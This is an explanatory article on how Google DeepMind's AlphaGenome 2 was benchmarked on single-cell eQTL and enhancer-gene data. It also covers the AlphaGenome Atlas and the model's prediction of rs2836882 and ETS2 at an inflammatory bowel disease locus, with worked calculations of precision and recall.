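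The study's five million cells came from 1,925 people, which is about 2,600 cells per person. If all 28 cell types were equally common, that would be 93 cells of each type per person, but their frequencies differ widely. A type that makes up one cell in a thousand would contribute fewer than three cells per person. The study can therefore detect much weaker effects in common T cells than in rare dendritic cells, and a test built on its results probably contains many more T cell effects than dendritic cell effects.

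Many single-cell studies look for eQTLs in pseudobulk data, with one pool for each donor and cell type. TenK10K's method, SAIGE-QTL, works with the count from every cell instead. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected RNA count for a gene in one cell = N × exp(α + βg + u).

Here N is the total amount of RNA counted in the cell, α sets the gene's usual level, and g is the number of copies of the alternative version that the donor carries (0, 1 or 2). β is the variant's effect, so if β is 0.2, each extra copy multiplies the gene's activity by e^0.2, or about 1.22. u is an offset shared by all cells from the same donor. Without it, the method would treat 93 cells from one person as 93 independent pieces of evidence about the variant, even though they all contain the same genome.

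TenK10K found common variants that probably regulate 83% of the 21,404 genes it tested. A follow-up study, *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases*, reports a total of 154,932 eQTLs across the 28 cell types. An earlier study, *Single-cell eQTL mapping identifies cell type-specific genetic control of autoimmune disease*, reported 26,597 eQTLs across 14 cell types, using 1.27 million cells from 982 donors. Differences in method account for some of the increase.

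### Turning eQTLs into a test

TenK10K found 154,932 eQTLs, but linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to tell which variants cause them. A benchmark needs variants labeled as causal or not, and fine-mapping can provide those labels. Researchers typically count a variant as causal if fine-mapping gives it a high probability, often above 90%, of altering a certain gene's expression in a certain cell type. For controls, they use variants with a very low probability, often below 1%. Good controls also resemble the causal variants in other ways, such as their distance from the gene. Otherwise a model could do well just by giving high scores to variants near genes.

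The model then scores every variant for the relevant gene and cell type. A variant counts as picked if its score is above a threshold, whether the predicted effect is an increase or a decrease. AlphaGenome 2 was trained only on reference genomes, so its training data did not include the answer key.

Two numbers describe how well the picks match the key:

- **Precision** is the share of picks that are causal.
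- **Recall** is the share of causal variants that the model picks.

A stricter threshold gives higher precision but lower recall. To compare models fairly, researchers can set each model's threshold so that all have the same precision, and then compare recall. Gayoso and colleagues did this at 90% precision and found that AlphaGenome 2 doubled the recall of causal single-cell eQTLs.

### The results

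The percentages appear in Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026). AlphaGenome 2 identified 30% of the causal variants and AlphaGenome 1 identified 16%, after Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the older model on single-cell data. For a set of 1,000 causal variants, the results would look like this:

| | AlphaGenome 2 | AlphaGenome 1, fine-tuned |
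|---|---|---|
| Variants picked | 333 | 178 |
| Causal variants among the picks | 300 | 160 |
| Wrong picks | 33 | 18 |
| Causal variants missed | 700 | 840 |

At 90% precision, 300 correct picks mean a total of 300/0.9, or about 333. AlphaGenome 2 finds 140 more causal variants than the older model but also makes about 15 more wrong picks.

The model still misses seven in ten causal variants, so a low score is weak evidence that a variant does nothing. A researcher who ruled out every candidate below the threshold would often rule out the causal one.

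The version of AlphaGenome 1 fine-tuned on single-cell data found only about half as many causal variants as AlphaGenome 2. Fine-tuning made the comparison more demanding. The original AlphaGenome 1 has no outputs for many of these cell types, so beating it would have proved little.

Gayoso and colleagues also compared AlphaGenome 2 with specialised models from two earlier studies, which were trained directly on single-cell data. One of these models takes a cell type or state as an input, as AlphaGenome 2 does. AlphaGenome 2 predicted the effects of eQTLs better than both, even though the specialised models had trained on the target datasets. That training showed them how active each gene is in the cell types being tested, but not what any variant does. Training on many more cells evidently helped AlphaGenome 2 more than training on the target cells helped the specialised models.

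### What the direction figures measure

Newzroom dot Africa also reports that AlphaGenome 2 identified 43% of "directional gene effects" and the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 identified 23%. *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* (Лищук, 2026), a Russian news report, calls these "direct" gene effects, which would mean effects that don't pass through another gene. "Directional" makes more sense, because an expression score has a sign and TenK10K measured whether each variant raises or lowers a gene's expression.

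The 43% is most likely another kind of recall, the share of all effects for which the model predicts the correct direction with a score above a threshold. On this reading, the researchers set the threshold so that a fixed share of the predictions above it are correct. Neither news report gives that share. The 43% cannot be the share of all variants for which the model gets the direction right, because random guessing would get about 50% right and both models would then be worse than chance.

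If the accuracy was 90%, 1,000 effects would yield about 478 predictions, 430 right and 48 wrong. For direction, 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses would be right half the time. A model would score 90% if 80% of its predictions were reliably correct and the other 20% were random guesses.

It also makes sense that AlphaGenome 2 does better on direction than on finding causal variants, because every variant in a test of direction presumably has a real effect and the model only has to predict which way it goes. At a disease locus, the researcher needs to know both which variant is causal and the direction of its effect. If the two tests used the same 1,000 variants, AlphaGenome 2 would get both right for at most 300 of them, or for 129 if success on one test were unrelated to success on the other. The actual number is probably closer to 300, because a variant with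 a large predicted effect should be easier on both tests.

### Why 90% precision may not hold at a disease locus

Precision depends on how many non-causal variants are among those tested, so a model with 90% precision on one set of variants won't necessarily be right about nine picks in ten on another.

This illustration assumes that the benchmark had one control for each causal variant. With 1,000 of each, the 33 wrong picks give a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. At the same threshold, across 1,000 loci that each have one causal variant and 20 non-causal ones, the model would still pick 300 causal variants. But it would also pick 3.3% of the 20,000 non-causal variants, or about 667, so precision would fall to 300/967, or 31%.

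In general, if R is the recall, F the false-positive rate and k the number of non-causal variants for each causal one,

precision = R / (R + kF).

The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would fall to the same 31%, because its recall and false-positive rate are both lower than AlphaGenome 2's by the same proportion. At these thresholds, AlphaGenome 2 makes more picks than the older model, but each pick is no more likely to be correct.

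The result changes a great deal if the benchmark had more controls, because the same 33 wrong picks would then come from a larger number of chances to be wrong:

| Controls per causal variant in the benchmark | Implied false-positive rate | Precision with 20 non-causal candidates per causal one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.17% | 90% |

Readers therefore need to know the benchmark's ratio to apply the 90% to a real locus. Even then, the controls may be easier to reject than the candidates at a real locus. A control far from any enhancer should score near zero, but the neighbours of a causal variant may sit in the same enhancer, where a one-letter change could well produce a sizeable score.

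A researcher can recover some of the lost precision by combining the model with fine-mapping. Say that AlphaGenome 2 picks V2 and none of the others at the invented autoimmune locus. With one control per causal variant, a causal variant is 0.30/0.033 = 9 times as likely to be picked as a non-causal one. It is 0.70/0.967 = 0.72 times as likely not to be picked. Multiplying each variant's fine-mapping probability by the matching factor gives

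- V1: 0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36
- V2: 0.25 × 9 = 2.25
- V3: 0.20 × 0.72 = 0.14
- V4: 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.04

These add up to 2.79, so V2's probability rises from 25% to 81% (2.25/2.79), and V1's falls from 50% to 13%. With ten controls per causal variant, the factor for a pick would be 90 instead of 9, and V2's probability would reach 98%.

That calculation assumes the relevant cell type is known. A researcher who doesn't know it will want scores for all 28 types, which gives every harmless variant 28 chances of a false positive. With a false positive rate of 3.3% per cell type, 61% of harmless variants would pass the threshold in at least one type if the errors were independent. Errors in similar cell types tend to occur together, so the true share would be lower, but still well above 3.3%.

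### Mistakes in the answer key

The labels for which variants are causal come from statistics, so some are wrong. A few non-causal variants labeled as causal have little effect on the measured recall. If the variants in the causal group have an average probability of 95% of being causal, about 50 in 1,000 are not. AlphaGenome 2's recall of the other 950 would be 300/950, or 32%, instead of 300/1,000, or 30%.

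Labeling errors can matter more among the controls, because there may be many more controls than causal variants. Suppose 1% of the controls are in fact causal and the model picks 30% of those, as it does for other causal variants. A precision of 90% allows 33 wrong picks. With 1,000 controls, three of those would be correct picks counted as mistakes. With 20,000 controls, there would be 60 such picks, which is over the limit, so the researchers would have to raise the threshold and recall would fall. The score would then understate the model's performance. But both AlphaGenome models were scored against the same labels, so these errors are unlikely to explain a nearly twofold difference between them.

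Fine-mapping also goes wrong when the causal variant isn't among the candidates. *Polymorphic tandem repeats influence cell type-specific gene expression* found that some of the effects in TenK10K involve tandem repeats, places where a short piece of DNA occurs several times in a row and the number of copies differs between people. If an analysis includes only single-letter changes, it may assign a repeat's effect to a nearby change that doesn't cause it. The test would then count a model's correct low score for that change as an error.

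The key would be more reliable if it drew on DNA accessibility as well as expression. TenK10K has also mapped how variants affect accessibility, using 3.5 million blood cells from 1,042 donors, and found 243,273 effects. A variant that both closes an enhancer and lowers a gene's expression in the same cell type is a more reliable entry than one supported only by expression data.

The choice of variants may be a bigger problem than errors in labelling them. Fine-mapping gives a variant a high probability only if it has a strong effect or few close neighbours. None of V1 to V4 reaches 90%, so a locus like theirs would contribute no causal variants to the benchmark. Close neighbours shouldn't make AlphaGenome 2 less accurate, because it scores each variant separately. Weak effects might, and Rosen and colleagues found that weak eQTLs resemble GWAS hits most. AlphaGenome 2 is probably worse at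 predicting weak effects, and if so, it will find fewer than 30% of the variants behind GWAS hits.

### From blood cells to disease

A model can pick the right variant for a gene in T cells without predicting whether that variant also acts in other cells. About half of the effects in TenK10K appear in only one or a few cell types. The rest are shared more widely, and a model that gave each variant the same score in all 28 cell types could still find many of them. So the 30% doesn't measure how often AlphaGenome 2 would identify the right cell type.

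In a stricter test, the controls would be variants that change the gene's expression in another cell type but not in the one being tested. To pass, a model would have to distinguish between the cell types. Such controls are hard to find for rare cell types, because a study may have too few of those cells to detect a real effect.

TenK10K took its cells from circulating blood, where most T cells are at rest. The dataset has no neurons, liver cells or gut lining cells, and a monocyte in the blood differs from the macrophage it becomes after entering a tissue. Blood is also among the easiest tissues to sample, so models have had plenty of blood data to train on. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether AlphaGenome 2 would have the same recall in the brain or the gut.

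Blood cells are at least relevant to diseases that involve the immune system. *federated single cell qtl meta analysis reveals novel disease mechanisms* (2026) combined 12 sets of blood data from 2,032 people and mapped eQTLs in six immune cell types. A bulk study of 43,301 whole-blood samples had not detected 42% of these eQTLs, and the undetected ones overlapped more strongly with disease loci than the rest did. Effects that researchers can detect only by separating cell types therefore seem especially useful for explaining disease, and AlphaGenome 2 is meant to predict these effects.

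The benchmark gives full credit for any real effect on a gene, whether or not the gene matters to a disease. Linking a gene to a disease takes further analysis. *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases* used the TenK10K eQTLs to look for genes whose activity affects any of 53 diseases. It reported 58,058 links between a gene, a cell type and a disease, involving 8,672 genes, which is an average of almost seven combinations of disease and cell type per gene. The links were informative, since drugs aimed at the genes they implicated were three times as likely to have won regulatory approval. But a perfect score on the benchmark would only put AlphaGenome 2 level with the measured eQTLs, and a researcher would still have to choose among the combinations of disease and cell type.

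This test can't assess most rare variants. If only three of the 1,925 donors carry a variant, chance differences between those three people can easily hide or mimic its effect. TenK10K therefore tested rare variants in groups, and found signals for 47% of genes. A group's signal means that at least one of its variants probably alters the gene, but doesn't identify which one, so it can't provide the labelled causal variants that a benchmark needs. AlphaGenome 2 doesn't use a variant's frequency, and selection tends to keep variants with large effects rare, so the model could conceivably do better on rare variants than on common ones. Checking this would require introducing the variants into cells one at a time.

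## Enhancer-gene links and scores for seven million common variants

TenK10K measured the effects of variants that its donors happened to carry. Researchers can also find which genes an enhancer regulates by switching it off and seeing which genes become less active. Linkage disequilibrium can't mislead them, because they choose which piece of DNA to disturb. These experiments provide another way to test a model like AlphaGenome 2.

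### How an experiment links an enhancer to a gene

The usual method is CRISPR interference. It uses a disabled form of Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in genome editing. The disabled form still binds its target but doesn't change the DNA sequence. Researchers fuse it to a repressor, a piece of protein that makes the cell pack the nearby DNA tightly. A short guide RNA that matches the enhancer's sequence brings the complex to the enhancer. Transcription factors can't attach to the tightly packed enhancer, so any gene that depends on it makes less RNA.

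At the invented autoimmune locus, a laboratory could silence the enhancer that contains V2 in T cells and compare them with T cells that received a harmless guide. If gene A's RNA falls from 100 units to 40 and gene B's stays at about 100, the enhancer regulates gene A but not gene B in T cells. If silencing the enhancer in monocytes changes neither gene's RNA level, the link doesn't exist there.

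This links the enhancer to gene A but does not show that any particular variant in it affects the gene. The enhancer accounts for 60 of gene A's 100 units, and the risk version of V2 removes half of that contribution, or 30 units. Another variant a few letters away might remove none. An enhancer-gene link therefore shows which gene a variant could affect, but predicting whether it does requires a variant score.

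To test many enhancers at once, researchers give a large pool of cells thousands of different guides. They then use single-cell sequencing to find which guides each cell received and how active its genes are. A clear fall in a gene's RNA is good evidence of a link, although some falls are indirect. For example, silencing an enhancer of gene A may also lower gene B's RNA if gene A's protein activates gene B. Finding no fall is weaker evidence that there is no link. If an enhancer accounts for 10% of a gene's RNA and only 100 cells carry its guide, ordinary variation between cells will probably hide the effect. Another enhancer may also compensate for the silenced one.

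### From experiments to a benchmark

A benchmark combines the results of such screens into a list of enhancer-gene pairs, each marked as linked or not linked. The model scores every pair, and a good model ranks the linked pairs above the others. *AlphaGenome Advancing Regulatory Variant Effect Prediction* (hyoo14, 2025) lists a benchmark of this type among the tests of AlphaGenome 1.

Most known enhancer-gene links are short, so a rule that assigns each enhancer to the nearest gene will often be right, which makes the task look easier than it is. That rule scores lower on a test of distal links, in which the enhancer and gene are some way apart. For these links, the model must also read enough DNA to cover both. Of 471 experimentally validated pairs, 465 (99%) fall within a million letters, according to text from the AlphaGenome 1 paper reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. That share is probably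 a little high, since screens seldom test pairs that are farther apart.

A bigger limitation is that most screens have used a few laboratory cell lines, especially a leukaemia line called K562, because screens need huge numbers of identical cells that tolerate the procedure. Hardly any have used neurons or cells taken directly from a gut or pancreas.

### How a model derives a link

A sequence model can imitate the experiment. The researcher scrambles the enhancer's letters, runs the model again in the same condition, and compares the predicted RNA for each gene:

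link score = log₂(expression with the enhancer intact / expression with it scrambled).

If the prediction for gene A falls from 100 to 40 in T cells, the score is log₂(100/40) = 1.32. If it falls from 50 to 49 in monocytes, the score is 0.03.

The other method uses gradients. For one gene in one condition, the software calculates how much the predicted expression would change if each letter of the input changed very slightly. The sizes of these gradients, added up across an enhancer, measure how strongly the gene's prediction depends on it. Gradients usually take less computation than scrambling because they need one run per gene rather than one per enhancer, and a million letters of DNA contain far more possible enhancers than genes. Google DeepMind's *User guide* lists input gradients among the software's outputs and covers plots in which arcs join enhancers to genes.

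Gradients can miss a link that scrambling would find. Say a gene has two enhancers that could each supply 6 units of RNA, but the gene cannot produce more than 10. Weakening either enhancer slightly leaves the output at 10, so the gradient is zero for both. Removing one altogether lowers the output to 6, a fall of 40%.

Earlier maps of enhancer-gene links are based on laboratory measurements instead of DNA sequence alone. ENCODE-rE2G, a widely used map, relies on data such as accessibility in the cell type concerned. The online catalogue of IGVF, a consortium that studies the effects of genetic variation, lists ENCODE-rE2G's predictions with one row for each enhancer and cell type and a score from 0 to 1. Such a map can't cover a cell type that lacks suitable measurements. It also links whole enhancers to genes, so V2 and a harmless variant in the same enhancer get the same link.

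### AlphaGenome 2's results

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 achieved the best performance yet at linking enhancers to genes. On distal links, it outperformed a fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and the two specialised single-cell models that it had also outperformed at predicting eQTL effects. This is consistent with the TenK10K result, since a model has to identify which enhancers a cell uses before it can predict the effect of a variant in one of them.

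Even the best model can be wrong about most of the links it predicts, because unlinked pairs greatly outnumber linked ones. This lowers precision, just as extra non-causal variants do at a disease locus. Precision falls further when a model searches the whole genome, where researchers have not already narrowed the candidates to likely enhancers.

### The two precomputed resources

Google DeepMind has already run the model on two large tasks so that researchers can look up the results. One produced an atlas of distal enhancer-gene links across the genome in hundreds of human cell types. Gayoso and colleagues call these links lineage-specific, meaning they can be present in one family of cells, such as blood cells, and absent from others.

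For most of these cell types, nobody has run a CRISPR interference screen, so the benchmark supports the atlas only indirectly. The model predicts links well in the cells where laboratories have tested them, which is a reason to place some trust in its predictions for other cells. Predicted links in blood cells probably deserve more trust than those in rare types of neurons, because they more closely resemble the tested cases.

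The other resource contains scores for nearly seven million variants, including both trait-associated variants and common variants in general. The scores address four questions that a GWAS leaves open: which variant acts, which gene it affects, in which direction, and in which cell. Лищук says the aim is to give researchers this information ready-made.

Seven million is less than 0.1% of all possible single-letter changes, but GWAS mostly examine these variants. The selection therefore shares a bias of GWAS. Newzroom dot Africa cites a 2025 review in *Frontiers in Genetics* that found that more than 90% of the studies published as of 2023 were of people of European descent. AlphaGenome 2 can score a variant found only in African populations as easily as any other, but the variant won't appear among the trait-associated ones unless a GWAS has included enough people who carry it.

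### From a GWAS locus to a ranked list

A researcher with a new locus could use the two resources as follows:

1. Fine-map the locus and keep every variant that still has a reasonable probability of being causal. Cutting the list too early risks losing the right one.
2. Look up the precomputed scores. Rare variants may be missing, and the researcher has to score those with the live model.
3. Choose the plausible cell types before looking at the scores.
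4. For each variant, note the gene with the strongest predicted change, the cell type, and the direction of the change for the version that raises the risk of disease.
5. Combine these results with the fine-mapping probabilities and sort the variants.
6. Check the top entries against evidence that doesn't come from AlphaGenome 2.

At the invented locus, V2 has a strong predicted effect in T cells and V4 a weaker one in monocytes. Suppose this time that both pass the threshold. As in the TenK10K example with one control per causal variant, a pick multiplies a variant's fine-mapping probability by 9 and a miss multiplies it by 0.72. After rescaling so that the four probabilities add up to one, the list is

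| Variant | Fine-mapping alone | Predicted effect of the risk version | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 25% | Gene A down 30% in T cells | 70% |
| V4 | 5% | Gene A up 22% in monocytes | 14% |
| V1 | 50% | None | 11% |
| V3 | 20% | None | 4% |

V4 moves from last place to second, although the association data gave it little support. If V2, the top entry, is causal, a drug should raise the activity of gene A, but if V4 is causal, a drug should lower it. A 70% probability would justify an experiment but not a drug programme.

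The atlas very likely links V2's enhancer to gene A in T cells, but this adds little evidence, because the same network produced the link and the variant score. A matching link in ENCODE-rE2G would be better evidence, because it rests on measurements from real cells, and a CRISPR interference experiment in T cells would be better still.

Links also can't always narrow the candidates to one gene. At the multiple sclerosis locus on chromosome 19, even a perfect map would probably link the shared enhancer to both *CD37* and *DKKL1*, so the researcher would still need to find out which gene affects the disease.

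### Type 2 diabetes, and what counts as confirmation

Google DeepMind also applied AlphaGenome 2 to type 2 diabetes. According to 文婷 (2026), in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*, the aim was to pick out the more suspicious variants from a very large number and identify the cells and genes involved, so that laboratories could run targeted experiments and look for drug targets. The article shows that the model can produce a shortlist for the disease, but readers can't judge from it whether the shortlist is right, because it names no locus, variant, gene or cell type for diabetes.

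Diabetes is a sensible disease to try because the relevant cells are hard to sample. Few living people will donate pancreas tissue for an eQTL study, for example. A variant could plausibly act in the beta cells of the pancreas, which make insulin, or in the liver, muscle and fat cells that respond to it.

For any such locus, it helps to check each part of the model's prediction separately. For example, the top entry might be a variant predicted to lower the activity of an insulin-secretion gene in beta cells. Earlier experiments may have shown that the gene affects insulin secretion, and beta cells are known to matter in diabetes. This evidence supports the choice of gene and cell, but it doesn't show that this variant, rather than a neighbouring one, lowers the gene's activity. A laboratory would have to edit the variant in beta cells or similar cells to establish that, and until then the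 variant and its direction of effect are predictions.

Agreement with known biology can also be weak evidence for the model. If the known gene is the one nearest to the variant, a researcher would have guessed it without a model. A correct answer is more impressive when the right gene is far away, when several cell types were plausible, or when the model also ruled out variants that fine-mapping favoured. Readers can learn little about the success rate from one success, because a developer can choose which loci to present. A fairer test would count how often the model's top entry is correct across every locus where experiments have settled the answer.

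### AlphaGenome Atlas

Google DeepMind had released a much larger set of predictions, made with AlphaGenome 1, two months earlier, on 8 September 2026. The collection, described in *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), covers every possible single-letter change in the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters, and each could change to any of three others, which gives some nine billion variants. The collection takes up a petabyte, or roughly 110 kilobytes per variant, enough for thousands of predicted effects on each one.

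The Atlas also condenses each variant's predictions into a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. This score combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind model, which predicts the damage done by changes to proteins. A separate 283.9-gigabyte file breaks each AVI score down into contributions that add up to it. These show whether a high score comes mainly from splicing, gene expression, transcription factor binding, or some other feature (Switzerland Omics, 2026).

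The AVI score ranks variants by overall impact, which suits rare diseases, where one variant can do great harm. It is less suited to a GWAS locus, because common risk variants usually have small effects and the causal one may not stand out. The score is also broken down by type of molecular effect, not by cell. To find the cell in which a variant acts, a researcher has to go back to the underlying predictions, where AlphaGenome 1 has difficulty distinguishing closely related cell types.

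In one of the first uses of the Atlas, Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues searched with the AVI score for variants that earlier studies of unsolved rare diseases had overlooked. They found one in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. The model predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which makes the protein abnormally long. Laboratory screens confirmed the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects.

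Other results have only statistical support so far. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter analysed the genomes of more than 54,000 people in the UK Biobank, looking for rare non-coding variants that affect the levels of proteins in the blood. He tested rare variants in groups, as TenK10K did, and variants with no effect dilute the signal from a group. If 5 of 100 variants near a gene have an effect, but a model can select 10 that include 4 of the 5, the share with an effect rises from 5% to 40%. Hawkes found 22% more non-coding associations when he grouped variants by their predicted effects. He then took the 1% of non-coding variants with the largest predicted impact and found 19 regions associated with body mass index. Researchers still have to identify the causal variant, the gene and the cell for each region.

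### Why the Atlas does not use AlphaGenome 2

Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at Google DeepMind, has given computing cost as the reason for not using the newer model. According to hyoo14, AlphaGenome 1 takes less than a second per prediction on an H100, an AI processor. At one second each, nine billion variants would take roughly 285 years on one processor, or 104 days on 1,000 processors. That would be expensive but feasible for a company of Google's size.

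AlphaGenome 2 needs a separate run for each condition. If each run takes as long as in AlphaGenome 1, covering the Atlas's nine billion variants in 500 conditions would take about 143,000 years on one processor. Restricting the list to seven million trait-associated and common variants reduces the number of runs to 3.5 billion, which is fewer than the nine billion in the Atlas.

Late conditioning would avoid most of this computation, but when Gayoso and colleagues supplied the condition only to the output layers or to the second half of the network, the model was hardly better than one with no condition. Most of the improvement came from supplying it to the first half and to the transformer in the middle. This earlier conditioning makes AlphaGenome 2 better at distinguishing cell types, but it also increases the computation needed to run the model across many of them.

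Researchers can combine the two models to study rare variants. Querying the Atlas is faster than running live predictions, so they can use it to reduce a long list of variants to a few hundred. Scoring 300 of these with AlphaGenome 2 in 20 plausible cell types then takes only 6,000 runs for the altered sequences. However, a variant that acts in only one cell type may appear unimportant in AlphaGenome 1's predictions and be dropped before AlphaGenome 2 could detect its effect.

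## A test on a solved case: ETS2 in inflammatory bowel disease

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaGenome 2 on a locus for inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. A laboratory had already worked out the variant, the gene and the cell at this locus. Geneticists have linked more than 240 loci to IBD. In *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2*, Stankey, Bourges and colleagues (2024) counted fewer than ten with an established mechanism, and their paper added one more.

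### A disease locus without genes

The locus lies on chromosome 21 in a "gene desert", a stretch of DNA with no protein-coding genes. Geneticists had known of its link to disease for more than a decade, according to *The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation*, a later review by the same team. The same version of the locus raises the risk of five inflammatory diseases: the two forms of IBD, ankylosing spondylitis (which affects the spine), primary sclerosing cholangitis (the bile ducts) and Takayasu's arteritis (the large arteries). Colocalisation indicated that all five share one genetic cause at this locus. Unusually, the risk version is the more common one, with a frequency of about 75% in Europeans and more than 90% in Africans.

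The team started with other groups' published maps of H3K27ac, a histone mark found at active enhancers, in different immune cells. These maps showed an enhancer at the locus that was specific to monocytes and macrophages.

Earlier studies had proposed three nearby genes, *PSMG1*, *BRWD1* and *ETS2*, as the cause. *ETS2* is the farthest from the locus, at about 290,000 DNA letters, but existing data from monocytes favoured it. In these cells, the locus physically touches the start of *ETS2*, and people with the risk version make more *ETS2* RNA.

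To test this directly, the researchers deleted 1,850 letters of DNA containing the enhancer from donors' monocytes. They then grew the cells into macrophages in a mixture of inflammatory substances, which they had picked from 67 ways of activating macrophages because it produced cells most like those of people with active IBD. All three genes became more active in unedited cells. In the edited cells, the activity of *PSMG1* and *BRWD1* changed as it had in the unedited ones, but *ETS2* activity rose far less.

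### Choosing among seven variants

Fine-mapping left seven candidates for the causal variant, all within about 2,000 letters of each other and almost always inherited together. The team therefore adapted the massively parallel reporter assay to work in macrophages, and used cells from eight donors. Some of the synthetic DNA pieces overlapped to cover the whole region, and others contained one or the other version of each candidate variant.

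Only one stretch of DNA, 442 letters long, acted as an enhancer. It contained three of the seven variants, two of which did not change the reporter gene's output. The third, rs2836882, had the largest effect of all seven, and its risk version, a G, increased the output.

The likely mechanism involves PU.1, a transcription factor that can attach to closed DNA in macrophages and begin to open it. In people with one copy of each version, more than four times as much PU.1 was attached to the risk copy as to the other copy. The DNA around the risk version was also more accessible. The enhancer region was about 2.5 times as active in people with two risk copies as in people with none.

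The evidence that rs2836882 is the causal variant is strong but incomplete. People who differ at this variant usually differ at the other six as well, so comparing their DNA accessibility or enhancer activity can't fully separate the effects of the seven. The reporter assay did separate them, but it tested the variants outside their normal place in the genome, and the deletion, which was made in the genome itself, removed 1,850 letters at once. The team did not change the single letter in living macrophages, and the paper calls rs2836882 the "putative" causal variant.

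### What ETS2 does in macrophages

A variant that raises *ETS2* expression matters to the disease only if *ETS2* affects inflammation. Earlier studies, mostly in cell lines or mice, had conflicting results on whether it promotes or suppresses inflammation.

Stankey and colleagues first disabled *ETS2* in human monocytes. The cells survived and matured into macrophages, but they released much less of several inflammatory signalling proteins. They also engulfed fewer particles and produced less reactive oxygen, which damages tissue during inflammation. Deleting the distant enhancer had the same effects as disabling the gene, which links the locus to inflammation through *ETS2*.

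Next they raised *ETS2*, as the risk version does, by putting its RNA into resting macrophages. Control cells received RNA with the reverse complement of the sequence, which doesn't encode the protein. Inflammatory genes became more active, and a larger dose had a larger effect. The treated cells came to resemble macrophages from the intestines of people with Crohn's disease.

Evidence from other IBD loci supported the same conclusion. More than 20 genes linked to IBD risk became less active when the team disabled *ETS2*. The researchers also compared 241 IBD loci with the full list of genes that *ETS2* regulates. None of five million matched sets of random variants overlapped more strongly with that list than the IBD loci did.

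No existing drug blocks the ETS2 protein. The team therefore searched a database of about 6,000 small molecules for those that change gene activity in the same way as the loss of the *ETS2* gene. The largest group of matches was MEK inhibitors, which block enzymes that regulate the ETS family of proteins. Doctors already use them for other diseases, such as neurofibromatosis. One of these drugs strongly reduced inflammation in macrophages. In intestinal biopsies from people with active, untreated IBD, it lowered the release of inflammatory proteins about as much as infliximab, a standard treatment. These results are promising, but MEK acts in many tissues, so long-term use could cause side effects. The researchers suggest delivering the drug only to macrophages.

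### What AlphaGenome 2 predicted

Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 the seven candidate variants. 文婷 reports that the model identified the correct one and predicted which gene it affects and in which type of immune cell. Newzroom dot Africa and Лищук report that the model predicted higher *ETS2* activity in gut macrophages. These details make the case much easier to check than the type 2 diabetes example, which didn't name a variant or gene.

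| | Laboratory study | AlphaGenome 2 | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | rs2836882, out of seven | The same variant | Yes |
| Gene | *ETS2* | *ETS2* | Yes |
| Direction | Risk version raises activity | Risk version raises activity | Yes |
| Cell type | Monocytes and macrophages | Gut macrophages | Broadly |
| Effect on inflammation | *ETS2* is necessary for macrophage inflammation, and extra *ETS2* induces it | No prediction | No, only experiments showed this |
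| Drug response | A MEK inhibitor reduces inflammation in macrophages and gut biopsies | No prediction | No, only experiments showed this |

The predicted effects on other genes and in other cells were presumably weaker, since only one gene and one kind of cell were singled out. But the news reports don't give the scores, so readers can't tell how far above the other six variants rs2836882 scored.

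The cell types match only broadly, because the model's prediction is for gut macrophages, while the laboratory study measured the variant's effects in monocytes from blood and in macrophages grown from them. The study also found that *ETS2* is especially active in inflammatory macrophages from the intestines of people with Crohn's disease, but it did not compare gut macrophages from people with different versions of rs2836882. The prediction is therefore a plausible extension of the laboratory result.

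The predicted effect may also differ in size from the real one. ETS2 binds its own enhancer and appears to strengthen it, so a small initial rise in ETS2 could lead to a larger one. AlphaGenome 2 uses the same condition for both versions of a sequence, as if the variant left the rest of the cell unchanged. Its score therefore probably includes the initial rise but not the feedback.

The model can't predict the last two rows of the table, because it predicts measurements of gene regulation, not how a macrophage behaves. Combined with the GWAS, its prediction would have suggested that a drug should lower *ETS2* activity. But reports conflicted on whether *ETS2* promotes inflammation, so a drug developer in 2023 would still have had good reason to hesitate.

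### Thirty minutes and a year and a half

James Lee, whose laboratory ran the 2024 study, told *Nature* that Google DeepMind had calculated the answer in 30 minutes, while his team's experiments had taken a year and a half (quoted in 文婷).

Half an hour would have been enough to search 128 tissues and cell types if AlphaGenome 2 takes one second per run, about the upper limit reported for AlphaGenome 1. That speed allows 1,800 runs, and scoring both versions of seven variants takes 14 runs for each tissue or cell type.

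But the two times don't cover the same work. The 30-minute analysis started from a list of seven variants, which researchers could draw up only after a large GWAS and fine-mapping, and ended with a prediction that a laboratory would still have to test. Even if the team had had the right prediction on the first day, they would have needed to delete the enhancer, disable and overexpress *ETS2*, and try the drugs.

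The model could have saved time mainly in choosing the variant. Published data had already pointed to monocytes and macrophages as the cells, *ETS2* as the gene, and higher activity as harmful. Those data could not distinguish between seven variants that people inherit together, so the team had to adapt an assay to a difficult kind of cell. With AlphaGenome 2, the team might have started by testing rs2836882.

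### How hard the case was

The correct prediction is more impressive because *ETS2* is the most distant of the three candidate genes, so the usual rule of choosing the nearest gene would have failed. A random guess among seven variants, three genes and two directions would also have had only a 1 in 42 chance of being right, even if the cell type were known.

The model also had to rank rs2836882 above two of the wrong variants that lie in the same 442 letters, so finding the enhancer would not have been enough. A simple search for standard PU.1 attachment sequences could easily have missed rs2836882, because it does not fall within one.

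The model also could not have learned the answer from disease data, because Gayoso and colleagues trained it only on DNA and measurements of gene regulation.

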